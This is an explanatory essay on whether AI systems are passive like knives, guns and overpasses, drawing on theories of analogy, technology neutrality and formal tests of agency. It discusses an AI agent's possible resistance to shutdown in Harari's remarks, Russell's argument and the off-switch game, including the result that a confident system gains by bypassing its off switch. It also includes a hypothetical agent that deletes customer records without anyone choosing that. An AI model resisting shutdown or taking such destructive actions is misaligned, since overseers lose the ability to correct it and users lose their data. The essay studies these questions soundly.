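# Are technologies passive? Comparing AI agents with tools, weapons and infrastructure

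## What does it mean to call a technology passive, and why would a comparison depend on it?

A passive technology has effects only as people choose and direct, and does not pursue or defend an aim. The usual example is a kitchen knife. People who argue about artificial intelligence (AI) often compare it with passive technologies such as guns, printing presses, nuclear weapons and the electricity supply. They argue that the methods societies used to learn to live with those technologies should also work for AI. The strength of this argument depends partly on whether AI systems are passive too, a question that most people who make the argument do not raise.

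The historian Yuval Noah Harari distinguishes AI from knives and atom bombs by its ability to make decisions. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he said that a knife can be used to make a salad or to kill a person, but "it is your decision what to do with the knife", whereas AI is "a knife that can decide by itself", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026). He had drawn the same contrast in London in September 2023. *‘Sapiens’ author says AI is an alien threat* (Taylor, 2023) quotes him as saying that "Atom bombs could not make decisions" and that a human decided to bomb Hiroshima. In 2023 he still counted AI as a tool, the first in history able to make decisions, but by 2026 he was calling it an agent.

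Both remarks contradict a usually unstated premise, familiar from the slogan that people, not guns, kill people. This premise, the passivity assumption, is that the thing being compared with a past technology is itself a passive artifact. The assumption has four parts: the thing is inert (it has no effect unless a person acts at the time of use), goal-less (it does not choose actions because of their outcomes), predictable (its maker or user can foresee its behaviour from its design and instructions) and non-resistant (it does nothing to prevent people from stopping, correcting or redirecting it).

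Harari uses the word "decide" to cover several of these at once. *AI futures* (2026), a blog post that paraphrases his views, contrasts AI with printing and radio, which were passive tools in human hands. On this account, AI has agency because it does not always do what its creators ask, and because nobody who opens a conversation with a chatbot knows in advance what it will say. The second reason concerns predictability, and a roulette wheel is unpredictable too. At Davos, Harari also claimed that AI agents can acquire a will to survive, which, if true, would bear on non-resistance. The Christian Post's *Historian Yuval Harari warns AI will take over religion, law and jobs* (2026) reports that he also linked agency to thought, saying "if they can think, they are agents". A system could have one of these features without the others, so a comparison with knives might still hold if AI lacks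 one part of passivity but fail if it lacks another.

### How a conclusion crosses from one case to the other

An analogy is a comparison between two objects or systems that picks out ways they seem alike. It becomes an argument when someone cites those likenesses to support a further one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) uses the standard terms "source" for the case one reasons from and "target" for the case one reasons to. In the general form it gives, the source resembles the target in certain known respects and has some further feature, so the target has that feature too, or one like it. In most such arguments the premises do not guarantee the conclusion, and how strongly they support it varies enormously. Engineers can predict stresses in a planned structure from water running through a system of pipes, because the equations for the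 two have the same form. The philosopher Thomas Reid noted in 1785 that other planets also circle the sun and turn on an axis, and thought it "not unreasonable" that they had inhabitants.

Much of this goes unstated. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, describes a step called "inference-projection". When the source has a feature that is tied to the structure the two cases share, and the target does not yet have it, people carry the feature over as a candidate inference. Someone who hears AI compared with a knife may well assume, without noticing, that a person controls the AI as a person wields a knife. The argument then includes a premise about AI that no one put forward.

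John Norton, a philosopher of science at the University of Pittsburgh, begins his treatment of analogy in *The Material Theory of Induction* with the barest version of the form, which he takes from a logic textbook that George Joyce published in 1936:

> S1 is P.
> S2 resembles S1 in being M.
> Therefore, S2 is P.

If S1 is fish, S2 is whales, M is living underwater and P is breathing through gills, both premises are true but the conclusion is false. Joyce saw that his schema allowed too many arguments, so he also required M and P to be causally connected. But Norton points out that living underwater is causally connected with having gills, so the whale argument meets this condition and still fails.

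This example misleads no one today because readers already know about whales. In Norton's more troubling examples, the knowledge came later. Sound travels in air and water waves travel in water, so nineteenth-century physicists supposed that light, being a wave, also had a medium, the ether. Heat passes from hot bodies to cold ones much as a fluid would, so people concluded that it was a conserved substance, until Joule and others showed that heat and work convert into each other. A warning against weak analogies would have done little to help these people, because the analogies were strong given what they knew. Anyone who compares AI with older machines is in a position more like theirs than like that of a modern reader considering the whale.

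### Norton's fact of analogy

According to Norton, an analogical inference is good when some fact covers both cases and is enough to yield the conclusion about the target, and resemblance alone supports nothing. He calls this fact the fact of analogy. It differs from one inference to the next, and no general rule will supply it.

His first example is Galileo's discovery of mountains on the moon. In 1610 Galileo reported that, through his telescope, the line between the lit and dark parts of the waxing moon looked ragged. Bright points appeared ahead of it, inside the dark part, then grew and joined the advancing light. Galileo compared this to sunrise on earth, when the sun lights the highest peaks while the plains are still in shadow.

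This looks like the bare schema at its best: the earth has moving shadows and mountains, the moon has moving shadows, so the moon has mountains. In Norton's reconstruction the earth hardly matters. The fact of analogy is that the moving dark patches on the moon arise in the same way as shadows on earth, where something blocks straight rays of sunlight. Grant that, and a point that catches the light ahead of the edge must stand above the surface. Its height follows by geometry. A ray that grazes the moon at the edge of the light and then strikes a peak at a distance *d* forms a right-angled triangle with the moon's centre, so that

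(*R* + *h*)² = *R*² + *d*²

where *R* is the moon's radius and *h* the height of the peak. For a peak that is small beside the moon, *h* is roughly *d*²/2*R*. Galileo saw some peaks light up more than a twentieth of the moon's diameter from the edge. That distance is a tenth of the radius, which makes *h* about a two-hundredth of the radius, or some five miles; Norton gives Galileo's own result as four. The earth appears nowhere in the calculation. Galileo could as well have mentioned a person's head turning in a lantern-lit room, Norton remarks, where the light catches the tip of the nose first.

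The argument can now fail only if its factual premise is false. Galileo had to assume that only shadows could produce light and dark that moved in this way. He also conjectured that a substance denser than the ether covers the moon. If that substance had bent sunlight strongly enough, the bright points might have been something like mirages. A doubter can therefore investigate whether something other than shadows could produce the pattern, a question that further likenesses between the moon and the earth would not settle.

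A similar inference about the moon failed. Its large dark depressions look like seas, and people still call them that, but they contain no water. The source and the target were the same as before, and so was the general likeness between them, but no fact about the moon implied that it had water.

An analogy can thus be sound for one conclusion and unsound for another, as a well-documented case from nuclear physics shows. In the 1930s physicists modelled the atomic nucleus as a drop of liquid. John Blatt and Victor Weisskopf listed the likenesses and differences in their treatise on nuclear physics, but they tested the model by working out which energy levels a nucleus would have if the model were right and comparing these with measurements, not by weighing one list against the other. The model was poor at predicting the excited states of nuclei but good at predicting the point at which a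 nucleus becomes liable to split, the application that had made it famous.

Courts reason in a similar way. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a woman who fell ill because of a dead snail in her bottle of ginger beer. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of this and later cases, the manufacturer owed her reasonable care because its product could foreseeably do harm and she had no chance to examine it first. A later court extended the principle to a firm whose careless repair had caused a lift to collapse. Another court declined to apply it to a workman injured by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew of its defects. Overall, the lift resembles the crane more than the bottle, but the courts grouped it with the bottle because in both cases the victim could not have examined the product first.

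### Bartha's objection

Paul Bartha, a philosopher at the University of British Columbia whose theory of analogy is the most developed rival to Norton's, agrees with Norton that no universal formula separates good analogies from bad. But Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, objects that Norton's account fits only some good analogies. In many others, people reach the fact of analogy only at the end of their reasoning. For example, the three medians of a triangle (the lines from each corner to the middle of the opposite side) meet at a single point, so a mathematician reasonably guesses that the four medians of a tetrahedron do too. She makes this guess before she has any general theorem about both shapes, and if she had the theorem, she would not need the analogy.

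Bartha's other main example comes from physics. Glowing hydrogen gives off light only at certain frequencies, and some nineteenth-century physicists, including George Stoney, suspected that atoms or molecules vibrate like tuning forks or violin strings. They therefore looked for whole-number ratios between the frequencies. They had no evidence for the underlying likeness apart from the analogy, but Bartha thinks the idea was still worth pursuing.

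Judging an analogy therefore requires partly formal criteria as well as facts. Bartha's own criteria start from the features that are essential to explaining the result in the source. At least one of these must have a known counterpart in the target, and none may be known to be absent there. An argument that meets these criteria shows only that its conclusion is a serious possibility worth investigating.

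Norton (2020), in *Author's responses*, agreed with almost all of this but denied that it affected his position. He was asking what justifies an analogical inference once somebody has made it, not how scientists find good analogies, and he accepted that a mixed account like Bartha's could help people who are looking for them. The fact that justifies an inference has to be true, but the person making the inference need not know it, just as many scientists reason well without being able to name a rule of logic. Norton thinks it is right to conclude that Stoney's inference had no warrant, because the supposed fact behind it was false. The hydrogen lines have a quantum-mechanical origin unrelated to strings.

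Bartha seems right about research, where a hunch that turns out false may still have been sensible to test. But people mostly compare AI with older technologies to support a law or a budget, or to argue that there is no need to worry, and for those purposes it is not enough for a conclusion to be worth investigating. Bartha's and Norton's accounts also agree in the case that matters most here, where a feature essential to the result in the source is known to be absent from the target. The argument then fails Bartha's test, and the factual claim that Norton requires is false.

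### Deterring the users of knives and of AI

One argument by comparison is that deterring knife users reduces knife crime, so deterring AI users will reduce AI harm. Assuming the claim about knives is true, the argument in its simplest form extends it to AI systems because people make and use both, and both can hurt others.

Nothing about being useful and dangerous makes deterrence work, though. If the threat of prison lowers the number of stabbings, it does so by way of somebody's choice: a person who might have stabbed someone expects punishment and refrains. The missing premise is therefore something like this:

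> Harm from AI comes about because a user decides on it, and a user who expected punishment would decide otherwise.

This claim is about AI systems, not knives. One can check it by examining cases where an AI system did harm and asking who, if anyone, decided on the harm and whether a penalty would have deterred them.

The first half of the premise is close to guaranteed for knives. A knife can't stab anyone by itself, so a person commits every stabbing. The argument's wording also helps, because "knife crime" excludes accidents, such as a cook slicing his thumb, while "AI harm" covers all harm, including harm nobody intended.

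With AI, the answer varies from case to case. A fraudster who uses a chatbot to write letters to pensioners has decided on the harm, so the premise fits him about as well as it fits a man with a knife. But if a clerk asks an AI system to free up space on the company's server and it deletes the customer records, the clerk did not intend the harm. The threat of punishment might still make clerks more careful about what they ask for, but that is a different mechanism and needs a different premise, that the clerk could have foreseen what the system would do.

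Knowing how such systems run makes it easier to see how the clerk's case could come about. A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, a word or a fragment of a word at a time. Developers make one by adjusting billions of numbers inside it until it predicts the next fragment well across an enormous body of writing, and they then train it further to follow instructions. The input text, called the prompt, often contains more than the user typed, since the company that runs the service adds standing instructions, and earlier messages or documents may be included too. The model produces only text, and nothing further happens unless a person or program acts on it.

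An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes a series of actions towards a goal. Most consist of a language model and ordinary software that connects it to tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a command line. The prompt lists the tools and the format for requesting each one. When the model's output contains a request, the software carries it out, adds the result to the prompt and runs the model again, so the next output depends on what came back. This repeats until the model's output contains no request, the software reaches a limit on time or cost, or a person steps in.

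In the clerk's case, he might type one sentence, and the model might first output a short plan (find the largest files, see which are in use, remove the others) and a command that lists files by size. The software runs the command and adds the list to the prompt. Near the top is a large folder with an uninformative name, which no program has opened for a year. The model then outputs a command to delete the folder, and the software runs that too. The result shows plenty of free space, and the model outputs a final message that the job is done. The clerk chose the goal and started the run, but neither he nor anyone else chose to delete the customer records in that folder. Developers can set the software to wait for a person's approval before running a command like that one. The clerk would then have made the decision himself, at least if he had read what he was approving and knew what was in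 the folder.

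## Do guns kill people, or do people?

"Guns don't kill people, people kill people" is a slogan of the National Rifle Association (NRA), the American gun-rights organisation. Opponents of gun control were already using versions of it in the 1910s, when New York passed one of the early state firearms laws, and by the 1970s it was on bumper stickers. Politicians still use it after mass shootings. In August 2019, after the attacks in El Paso and Dayton, President Donald Trump said that mental illness and hatred pull the trigger, "not the gun". *Why Guns Are More Than Neutral Objects*, published by New Global Politics, noted that his words closely followed the NRA's slogan.

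The slogan contains no conclusion about the law. Anyone who wants to use it against gun control has to supply the missing steps, perhaps like this:

> A gun does nothing until a person uses it.
> If a thing does nothing until a person uses it, the user, not the thing, is to blame for any harm.
> The law should restrict only what is to blame for harm.
> Therefore, the law should punish people who misuse guns and not restrict guns.

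The slogan makes it easy to confuse three claims: that guns do not act, that guns are not to blame, and that governments should not regulate guns. Hardly anyone disputes the first, but a person can accept it and still want strict gun control. A pill does nothing until someone swallows it, and governments restrict pills without deciding whether a pill can be blamed. American law controls machine guns more tightly than hunting rifles, although neither fires on its own. If people do the killing, it matters who can get a gun, and Mike Thompson, an American congressman who owns guns, has used the slogan to argue for background checks.

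The argument from "guns do not act" to "leave guns alone" needs a further claim about what would happen if fewer people had guns, for instance that those who now kill with guns would kill as many people by other means. The criminologist Marvin Wolfgang proposed something close to this in 1958, when he hypothesised that killers would substitute one weapon for another. This is a claim about behaviour, and evidence can count against it. In 2018 Anthony Braga and Philip Cook found that the calibre of a gun affects gun deaths. Their finding does not show how many people would die if there were no guns, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the weapon makes no difference.

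### Pitt's search for values in a bridge

The claim that guns are not to blame is a case of the value-neutrality thesis, the view that artifacts have no moral value in themselves and only how people use them is good or bad. Philosophers of technology widely reject the thesis, as Boaz Miller reports in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* (2021), while the public and many engineers take it for granted. Joseph Pitt is an exception among the philosophers, and he took the title of his 2014 defence of neutrality from the gun slogan.

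Pitt's main target was an example from Langdon Winner's 1980 paper *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* Winner claimed that Robert Moses, the planner behind the Long Island parkways, deliberately made the overpasses too low for buses, which kept Black New Yorkers who depended on public transport from reaching the beaches. Historians have disputed the story, but if it is true, the overpasses enforced a racist policy regardless of what the drivers under them wanted.

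As Miller reconstructs it, Pitt's argument is that if artifacts contained values in any interesting sense, people could find those values by observation, and they cannot. Pitt asks the reader to point to the racism in the drawing of an overpass. The drawing gives a height, but it also gives the depth of the roadbed, and nothing in it shows that one number expresses a value while the other is mere engineering. The finished overpass is only bricks, stones and pavement. People also disagree about what a structure stands for. A university president may see a football stadium as a source of prestige, while a player sees it as a step towards a professional career, and Pitt asks whose values the stadium is supposed to contain.

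Pitt bases this on his view that a value is a person's endorsement of a state of affairs, which moves that person to act. On this view, concrete has no values because it doesn't endorse anything. Pitt grants that engineers weigh cost against safety when they choose how to cast a ceiling. But he argues that every human decision involves values in that way, so it is trivial to say that decisions about technology do.

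Miller answers with a test. An artifact embodies a value if its function carries that value, certain physical features are needed to perform the function well, and nothing else would reasonably justify those features. For example, some city benches have high bars between the seats, which stop homeless people from lying down. The bench embodies hostility to the homeless if the bars have no other good purpose, but it may not if the city put them there to help elderly people stand up. The test also gives Pitt a way to distinguish the depth of a roadbed, which has an engineering reason, from the height of the overpasses, which on Winner's account had none.

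As for triviality, Miller points out that artifacts last, so a decision built into one can outlast both the people who made it and the opinions behind it. Racial attitudes in the United States have changed a great deal since Moses's time, but his overpasses still keep buses off the parkways. The New York subway's builders could have made it accessible to people with disabilities at the start, but to do so now, the city would have to dig up much of it and move water, electricity and communications lines.

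In *Technology and Neutrality*, Sybren Heyndels (2023) defends Pitt against part of this reply. Miller also argued that a value can be present without being recognisable. A blind woman might admire great archers but be unable to recognise one, and a design like the overpass works so well partly because few people notice it. Heyndels answers that the woman might recognise a good archer by how he talks about archery or how long he takes to shoot, and that a value can be hard to notice without being impossible to find. Miller gives no example of a value in an artifact that nobody could detect, which he would need to refute Pitt's first premise.

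Heyndels nevertheless rejects neutrality. He thinks Pitt is wrong to treat an overpass as a mere physical object. A complete list of its masses and dimensions would not show what it is for or whether it works badly. Artifacts have functions, and researchers discover them by ordinary means. Historians who disagree about why Moses built low overpasses, for example, argue about sources. Once they establish a purpose, people can judge it morally.

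This last step may not satisfy Pitt, since an archive can show what Moses intended but not that his intention was wrong. Heyndels has a stronger argument that a single possible counterexample would refute Pitt's thesis, because Pitt holds that artifacts *cannot* embody values. It therefore matters little whether Winner had his history right.

### Decent people with better nets

In *When Technologies Makes Good People Do Bad Things*, Morrow (2013) sets out a version of the neutrality thesis that concerns the people who use a technology. On this version, an invention can have bad consequences on balance only if people have "vicious" preferences that affect how they use it, or if users with decent preferences act out of ignorance. It can have good consequences on balance only if people have decent preferences, or if vicious users act out of ignorance. A vicious preference is one that deserves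 condemnation merely for being held, such as a wish to see an innocent person hurt. All other preferences count as minimally decent, including ordinary impatience and a reluctance to make large sacrifices for strangers.

The argument for this thesis starts from the premise that an invention affects the world only through people's use of it or their reactions to its possible use. A user who knowingly brings about a bad result has a vicious preference. If he does not know the result will be bad, his ignorance explains the harm, as with the makers and users of thalidomide, an anti-nausea drug with disastrous side effects. The same reasoning applies to good results, so there seems to be nothing to credit or blame the technology for.

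Morrow thinks the argument fails because technology changes what people's options cost them. He imagines Iris, a lover of musicals who lives three hours from New York. Let *B* be the value to her of a Broadway show, *L* the value of one at her local theatre, and *c* the cost to her of an hour's travel. Ignoring the short trip to the local theatre, she stays at home as long as

*L* > *B* − 6*c*

A new high-speed train then cuts the journey to one hour each way, so the right-hand side becomes *B* − 2*c*. If *B* exceeds *L* by more than 2*c* but less than 6*c*, Iris now goes to Broadway, even though her tastes haven't changed.

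The change is harmless for Iris, but the same mechanism can ruin a fishery. Traditional methods make it difficult to take so many fish that the stock cannot recover, while industrial equipment makes it easy. All the crews would do better in the long run if everyone held back, but once enough of them are overfishing, a crew that stops loses its income without saving the fish. The crews may know all this, and none of them has to want the stock to collapse. Since the harm can arise without vicious preferences or ignorance, the thesis is false. The argument for neutrality treated each effect as something a user intends, but here the bad effect is the sum of many actions, each done for an ordinary reason.

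A defender can reply that it is a vice to go on overfishing. But Morrow argues that morality does not require people to make constant sacrifices for the general good, especially when one person's sacrifice would achieve almost nothing. Even if such selfishness deserves blame, it is so common that inventors have to take it into account. Putting all the blame on users is like blaming the harm from a toxic insecticide on the human body's susceptibility to poison.

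The philosopher John Danaher, in a 2017 article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), finds this too lenient. He argues that a fisherman who understands overfishing and knows he contributes to it deserves some censure. Danaher seems right, but a limit on nets could save the fish whether or not the fishermen are guilty, so regulators need not settle that dispute first. Rejecting neutrality also isn't enough to justify regulation. Morrow himself points out that the effects of inventions are very hard to predict, and that engineers might stop inventing if society punished them for what others did with their work.

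### Value-laden and still passive

Morrow denies that technologies are neutral, but he does not say that they act, and he says that his model does not make technology autonomous. The train changes what Iris does only because of what she already prefers, and benches and trawlers work the same way.

Guns can favour one kind of society over another without acting. Andrew Feenberg, in *On Guns and other Devices*, describes how the Tokugawa government of seventeenth-century Japan collected guns and brought gun makers under its control. Members of the upper class learned to kill with a sword from childhood, and their rule rested on being better fighters. An untrained commoner with a gun could kill a samurai, and Feenberg thinks the government feared this. He concludes that guns and swords have opposed political implications, though he grants that guns "do not prefer to kill either cops or robbers".

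An artifact is value-laden if its design or its effects favour some ends or some people over others. A gun can be value-laden and still passive, because it has its effects only as people choose and direct. This distinction matters for comparisons with AI because people can easily mistake an argument that technologies are not neutral for proof that they were never passive. If Winner and Miller are right about the overpasses, such structures can keep a policy in effect long after the person who made it has died, but they do not choose actions for their outcomes or resist demolition.

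### Latour's gun in the hand

The French sociologist Bruno Latour comes closest of these critics to denying passivity as well. *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans*, a chapter of his book *Pandora's Hope* (Latour, 1999), starts from the gun slogan. He writes that the NRA sees a gun as a "passive conductor" that carries good and evil equally well, while the NRA's opponents think the gun transforms its owner, turning a citizen who would otherwise only have been angry into a criminal. Latour admits that he is caricaturing both sides. He thinks both wrongly assume that the person and the gun each have a fixed nature before they come together.

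Latour argues that when a person who cannot reach a goal alone picks up a gun, the two form a new actor, whose goal may also be new. Someone who only wanted to injure an enemy may want to kill once he is holding a gun. Latour attributes the action to the whole combination, just as he says that the U.S. Air Force flies, rather than its B-52s. He concludes that people and things must share responsibility for what they do together.

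Latour rejects the word "passive". One purpose of his earlier paper *On Technical Mediation* (1994) was "to give activity back to objects", and in the later chapter he says that nonhuman things can have goals. But he adds that engineers would call these functions. A gun can have the function of firing bullets without choosing anything. Somebody also has to take Latour's gun out of the drawer, and nothing in his account suggests that the gun would stop its owner from putting it back. The introduction to Latour's *Where Are the Missing Masses?* says that his school, actor-network theory, does not claim that machines think like people or decide how to act.

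He mainly disputes the idea that people bring settled intentions to their tools. If he is right, a gun partly shapes what people choose to do with it, although the shot still depends on a choice. The strength of this influence seems to vary. Miller, discussing a similar view held by the philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek, points out that people experience the same technology differently. Miller carried an M-16 for about three years of military service, and it felt to him like a heavy broomstick. Geoffrey Canada, whom Miller quotes, carried a gun as a teenager in the South Bronx and knew that if he kept carrying it, he would sooner or later pull the trigger.

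Latour therefore denies that technologies are neutral. He also denies that they are passive, but in a broader sense than the one that matters for comparisons with AI. He applies the same vocabulary to an overhead projector, so being an actor in his sense does not distinguish an AI agent from a projector, or make a gun similar to a system that selects its own next step.

### The human who was always there

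According to Danaher, neutrality seemed plausible for so long because, for most of history, a technology could have an effect only if a human had conceived it, made it and used it. He calls this a "dyadic relationship" between humans and technology. There was always a person to share the praise or blame, and because people are used to praising and blaming one another, they easily assumed that this person deserved all of it. In many comparisons between AI and guns, the presence of that person is what Norton would call the fact of analogy.

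The case of the clerk whose AI agent deleted the customer records fits Morrow's definition of neutrality, since the clerk had decent preferences and acted out of ignorance. But Danaher worries that the ignorance clause makes neutrality too easy to establish. He would rather count a technology as neutral in such cases only when the user was to blame for not knowing. By that standard, the clerk's case supports neutrality only if he should have known what the agent might do.

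Danaher considered a more radical change, in which a technology developed preferences and values of its own and acted on them. This would remove the reason neutrality had seemed plausible, because the technology's effects would no longer have to come from what a human user wanted. In 2017 he thought AI was "almost there, but not quite", and that people could still see every technology as one half of a pair with a human being.

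## Which separate properties make up passivity?

An artifact can lack one of the four parts of passivity (inertness, goal-lessness, predictability and non-resistance) and keep the rest. A landmine explodes with no user present, yet it has no goals. A die is unpredictable, although it does nothing until someone throws it. Danaher seemed to have a single scale in mind when he wrote that AI was "almost there", with guns at one end and machines that have their own values at the other. Each part of passivity supports a different kind of policy, so anyone who wants to apply a policy for knives or guns to AI needs to know which parts AI lacks.

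### Inertness and predictability

An artifact is inert if nothing happens after its user has set it up and everyone has walked away. A hammer on a bench does nothing, while a thermostat keeps switching the heating on and off for years. Inertness comes in degrees, depending on how long an artifact keeps having effects after the last human decision. An electric kettle runs for a few minutes after somebody presses the switch, and a burglar alarm may sound months after somebody sets it.

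A landmine is not inert, although it is a harder case. The soldier who laid it may have left years before it explodes. Its victim acts at the time of the explosion, by stepping on it, but only action by a user counts, and the victim isn't using the mine and has decided nothing about it.

Inertness supports policies that control access and triggers. If a gun does nothing until somebody fires it, a government can prevent shootings by limiting who may own one, and a parent can prevent them by locking the cabinet. Controls on who may buy and lay mines also help, but a mine in the ground has no user whose access anyone could withdraw.

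An artifact's predictability can be tested by giving an engineer its design and instructions, asking her to write down what it will do in a set of new situations, and counting how often she is right. Her score will depend on what she has to forecast. She can't predict the next throw of a fair die, but she can predict that about a sixth of a long run of throws will be sixes. A club player facing a strong chess program can predict that she will lose, but not which moves the program will make. If she could, she would play as well as it does. So an artifact can be predictable in its frequencies or results without being predictable in each act. It is least predictable when it does things that nobody thought to list as possibilities.

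Predictability makes testing before sale useful. Engineers can crash a few cars and draw conclusions about every car of that model because the cars on the road behave like the ones in the laboratory. It is often enough to know how frequently each outcome occurs. For example, a casino can test a die by throwing it many times. Testing is much less useful when a product's behaviour depends on circumstances that the testers did not think to reproduce.

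### Two tests for a goal

Goal-lessness supports the policy of looking for human intent when a technology does harm. A technology without goals does not choose its actions for their outcomes, so if anyone intended the harm, it was a person, and the police can look for that person.

A rough test of whether something has goals is to block its usual route to an outcome and see whether it finds another. A boulder rolling towards a river stops at a wall, while a thirsty dog goes round it. The more kinds of obstacle something can get round, the more goal-directed it is. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, have helped to develop two criteria that are more exact.

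Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that people can explain the same system either mechanically or by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. They turn this into a contest between two ways of forecasting what a system will do. The device description is a rule that gives an output for each input. The agent description names a goal and predicts that the system will mostly take the best available action for reaching it. Let *D* be the probability that device descriptions, averaged together, gave to the behaviour that the system then showed, and let *G* be the same for agent descriptions. If the two start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

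*P*(agent) = *G* / (*G* + *D*)

The most general version of the method gives longer descriptions less weight in the average, so a simple goal counts for more than a long list of rules that predicts equally well.

The researchers tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each possible goal was to reach one of the balloons, and each possible device rule determined the next move from the previous move and whatever was in the square ahead. When the triangle ran in circles, the device description fit its path much better. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, its path was about 940 times as probable under the agent description as under the device description. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away was still classified as an agent, because the balloon was so hard to reach.

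A triangle that moved at random for 100 steps was classified as a device, with a probability of 92 per cent. But the device and agent descriptions both predicted its moves less well than giving each of the four directions a one-in-four chance every time, so the figure means only that the device description was less bad than the agent one. Other random processes, such as rolls of a die, would presumably be classified in the same way.

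Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this method considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is very good at stopping the water, but only by accident. If the pipe were wider, the rock would not adjust. Their own criterion concerns such changes: an agent is a system that would adapt its policy (the rule by which it picks an action in each situation) if its actions affected the world differently. Write *K* for the way actions lead to outcomes and *π*(*K*) for the policy the system has once it has had a chance to learn about *K*. The system is an agent if, for some change from *K* to *K*′ that matters to its goal,

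*π*(*K*) ≠ *π*(*K*′)

The paper's example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it reaches the square it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite one. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse heads right, it finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it heads left, with probability 0.3. If an experimenter swaps the odds for the cheese, these figures swap too, and a mouse that has learned of the change will head left. To check that the mouse is adjusting for the sake of the outcome, the experimenter can also make its choice have no effect on where it ends up. The mouse should then stop adjusting to the position of the cheese.

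### The thermostat and the trained network

The agents-and-devices criterion gives no clear answer for a thermostat. One can describe a thermostat as a device ("if the temperature is below the setting, start heating") or as an agent ("keep the temperature close to the setting"), and the two descriptions are about equally simple. Orseau and colleagues therefore put the probability that a thermostat is an agent near a half.

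Kenton and colleagues' criterion in *Discovering Agents* counts a thermostat as an agent only when it is considered together with the process that created it. Suppose somebody replaces the heater with a machine that cools the room. The thermostat will still switch the machine on when the room is cold, making the room colder, so it is not an agent on its own. But designers who knew about the cooling machine would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and the process that created it are together an agent. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), which proposes a more demanding standard, also denies that the device alone is an agent, on the ground that it compares two temperatures without appraising whether the difference matters.

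The criteria diverge more sharply for trained game-playing programs. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, includes a network that can choose strong moves without looking ahead. A mechanical description of this network would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts its moves well, so Orseau and colleagues see a strong case for describing it as an agent. By the other criterion it is probably not an agent, because its way of choosing moves is fixed after training. If someone secretly changed the rules so that the player with less territory won, the training process would adapt, but the trained network would go on playing for more territory.

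AI agents fall between these cases. Developers usually fix the numbers inside a language model before they release it, so in that respect the model resembles the AlphaGo network. But an AI agent also receives the results of its own actions. Suppose the delete command in the clerk's case had only moved the folder to a recycle bin on the same disk. The next prompt would have shown that the disk was still full, and the model might well have produced a command to empty the bin. One could say that the model changed its policy because the action had a different effect, or that it applied a single fixed policy to a new input. Kenton and colleagues accept that their method's results depend on which variables someone includes when modelling the system.

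Some critics think that whether a system has goals depends entirely on how someone describes it. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that anyone can describe any system with inputs and outputs as pursuing a goal. By this argument, a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20° can have the goal of doing so, and a rock can have the goal of rolling down a hill. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a measurement shows only how well some formal model fits the system.

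Every test does seem to need a choice of frame. Orseau and colleagues say that their probability is subjective and depends on the observer's background knowledge. But this is a smaller problem for policy than for theory. A regulator who wants to know whether blocking one route to a harm will prevent it has already chosen the outcome and the system she is worried about. Within that frame, she can find the answer by experiment, and how people describe the system won't change the result, just as it wouldn't change whether a fence stops a rock.

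The creation process, which Kenton and colleagues consider, also matters when investigators look for intent. If a thermostat overheats a nursery, they can trace its settings back to an engineer who chose them. A trained network's policy was shaped by a largely automatic process. A person started that process and chose what it rewarded, but may never have chosen the behaviour that did the harm.

### Non-resistance and the off-switch game

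To test whether a system resists being stopped, one can try to stop it many times, sometimes when it could detect the attempt beforehand and sometimes when it could not. If the attempts fail more often when it could detect them, it resists. This is a fairer test than how hard the system is to stop, since a loaded goods train takes a long time to brake but does not resist. Mild resistance might mean delaying or withholding information, and severe resistance might mean disabling the off switch. Non-resistance makes it easier for a manufacturer or government to correct a mistake in a product already in use, by recalling it or switching it off.

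The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that a machine can have a reason to resist being switched off even if no programmer gave it an instinct for self-preservation, which some people have thought necessary. Almost any goal is harder to reach for a machine that is off, or as he puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2016) presents a simple mathematical model for finding out when this argument holds.

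The game has two players, a human and an AI system. The system has an action available that is worth *u* to the human. It aims to do what is best for her, but it may not know *u*. It has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing the human. This is worth *E*[*u*], the average of the possible values of *u*, weighted by their probabilities.
- It can shut itself down, which is worth 0.
- It can defer, by proposing the action and waiting while she decides whether to switch it off.

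A rational human allows the action if *u* is positive and switches the system off if *u* is negative, so deferring gives the larger of *u* and 0, with expected value *E*[max(*u*, 0)]. This is never less than *E*[*u*] or 0, because max(*u*, 0) is never less than *u* or 0.

Suppose *u* is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Then

acting: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2
deferring: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

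The system gains 4 by leaving the off switch alone, because the human will stop it exactly when it would otherwise do harm. Her decision is evidence of what she wants. If the system treated being switched off as a random event, it would gain nothing by waiting for her decision.

If the system is certain that *u* = +10, and the human wrongly stops it one time in ten, acting is worth 10 and deferring is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. So a system with no survival instinct, which wants only what is good for her, can still do better for her by disabling the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in general, a system certain of the human's preferences has a reason to bypass her unless she is perfectly rational. They don't think bypassing the human is always a fault. For example, a driverless car taking a toddler to nursery school should not give the child an off switch.

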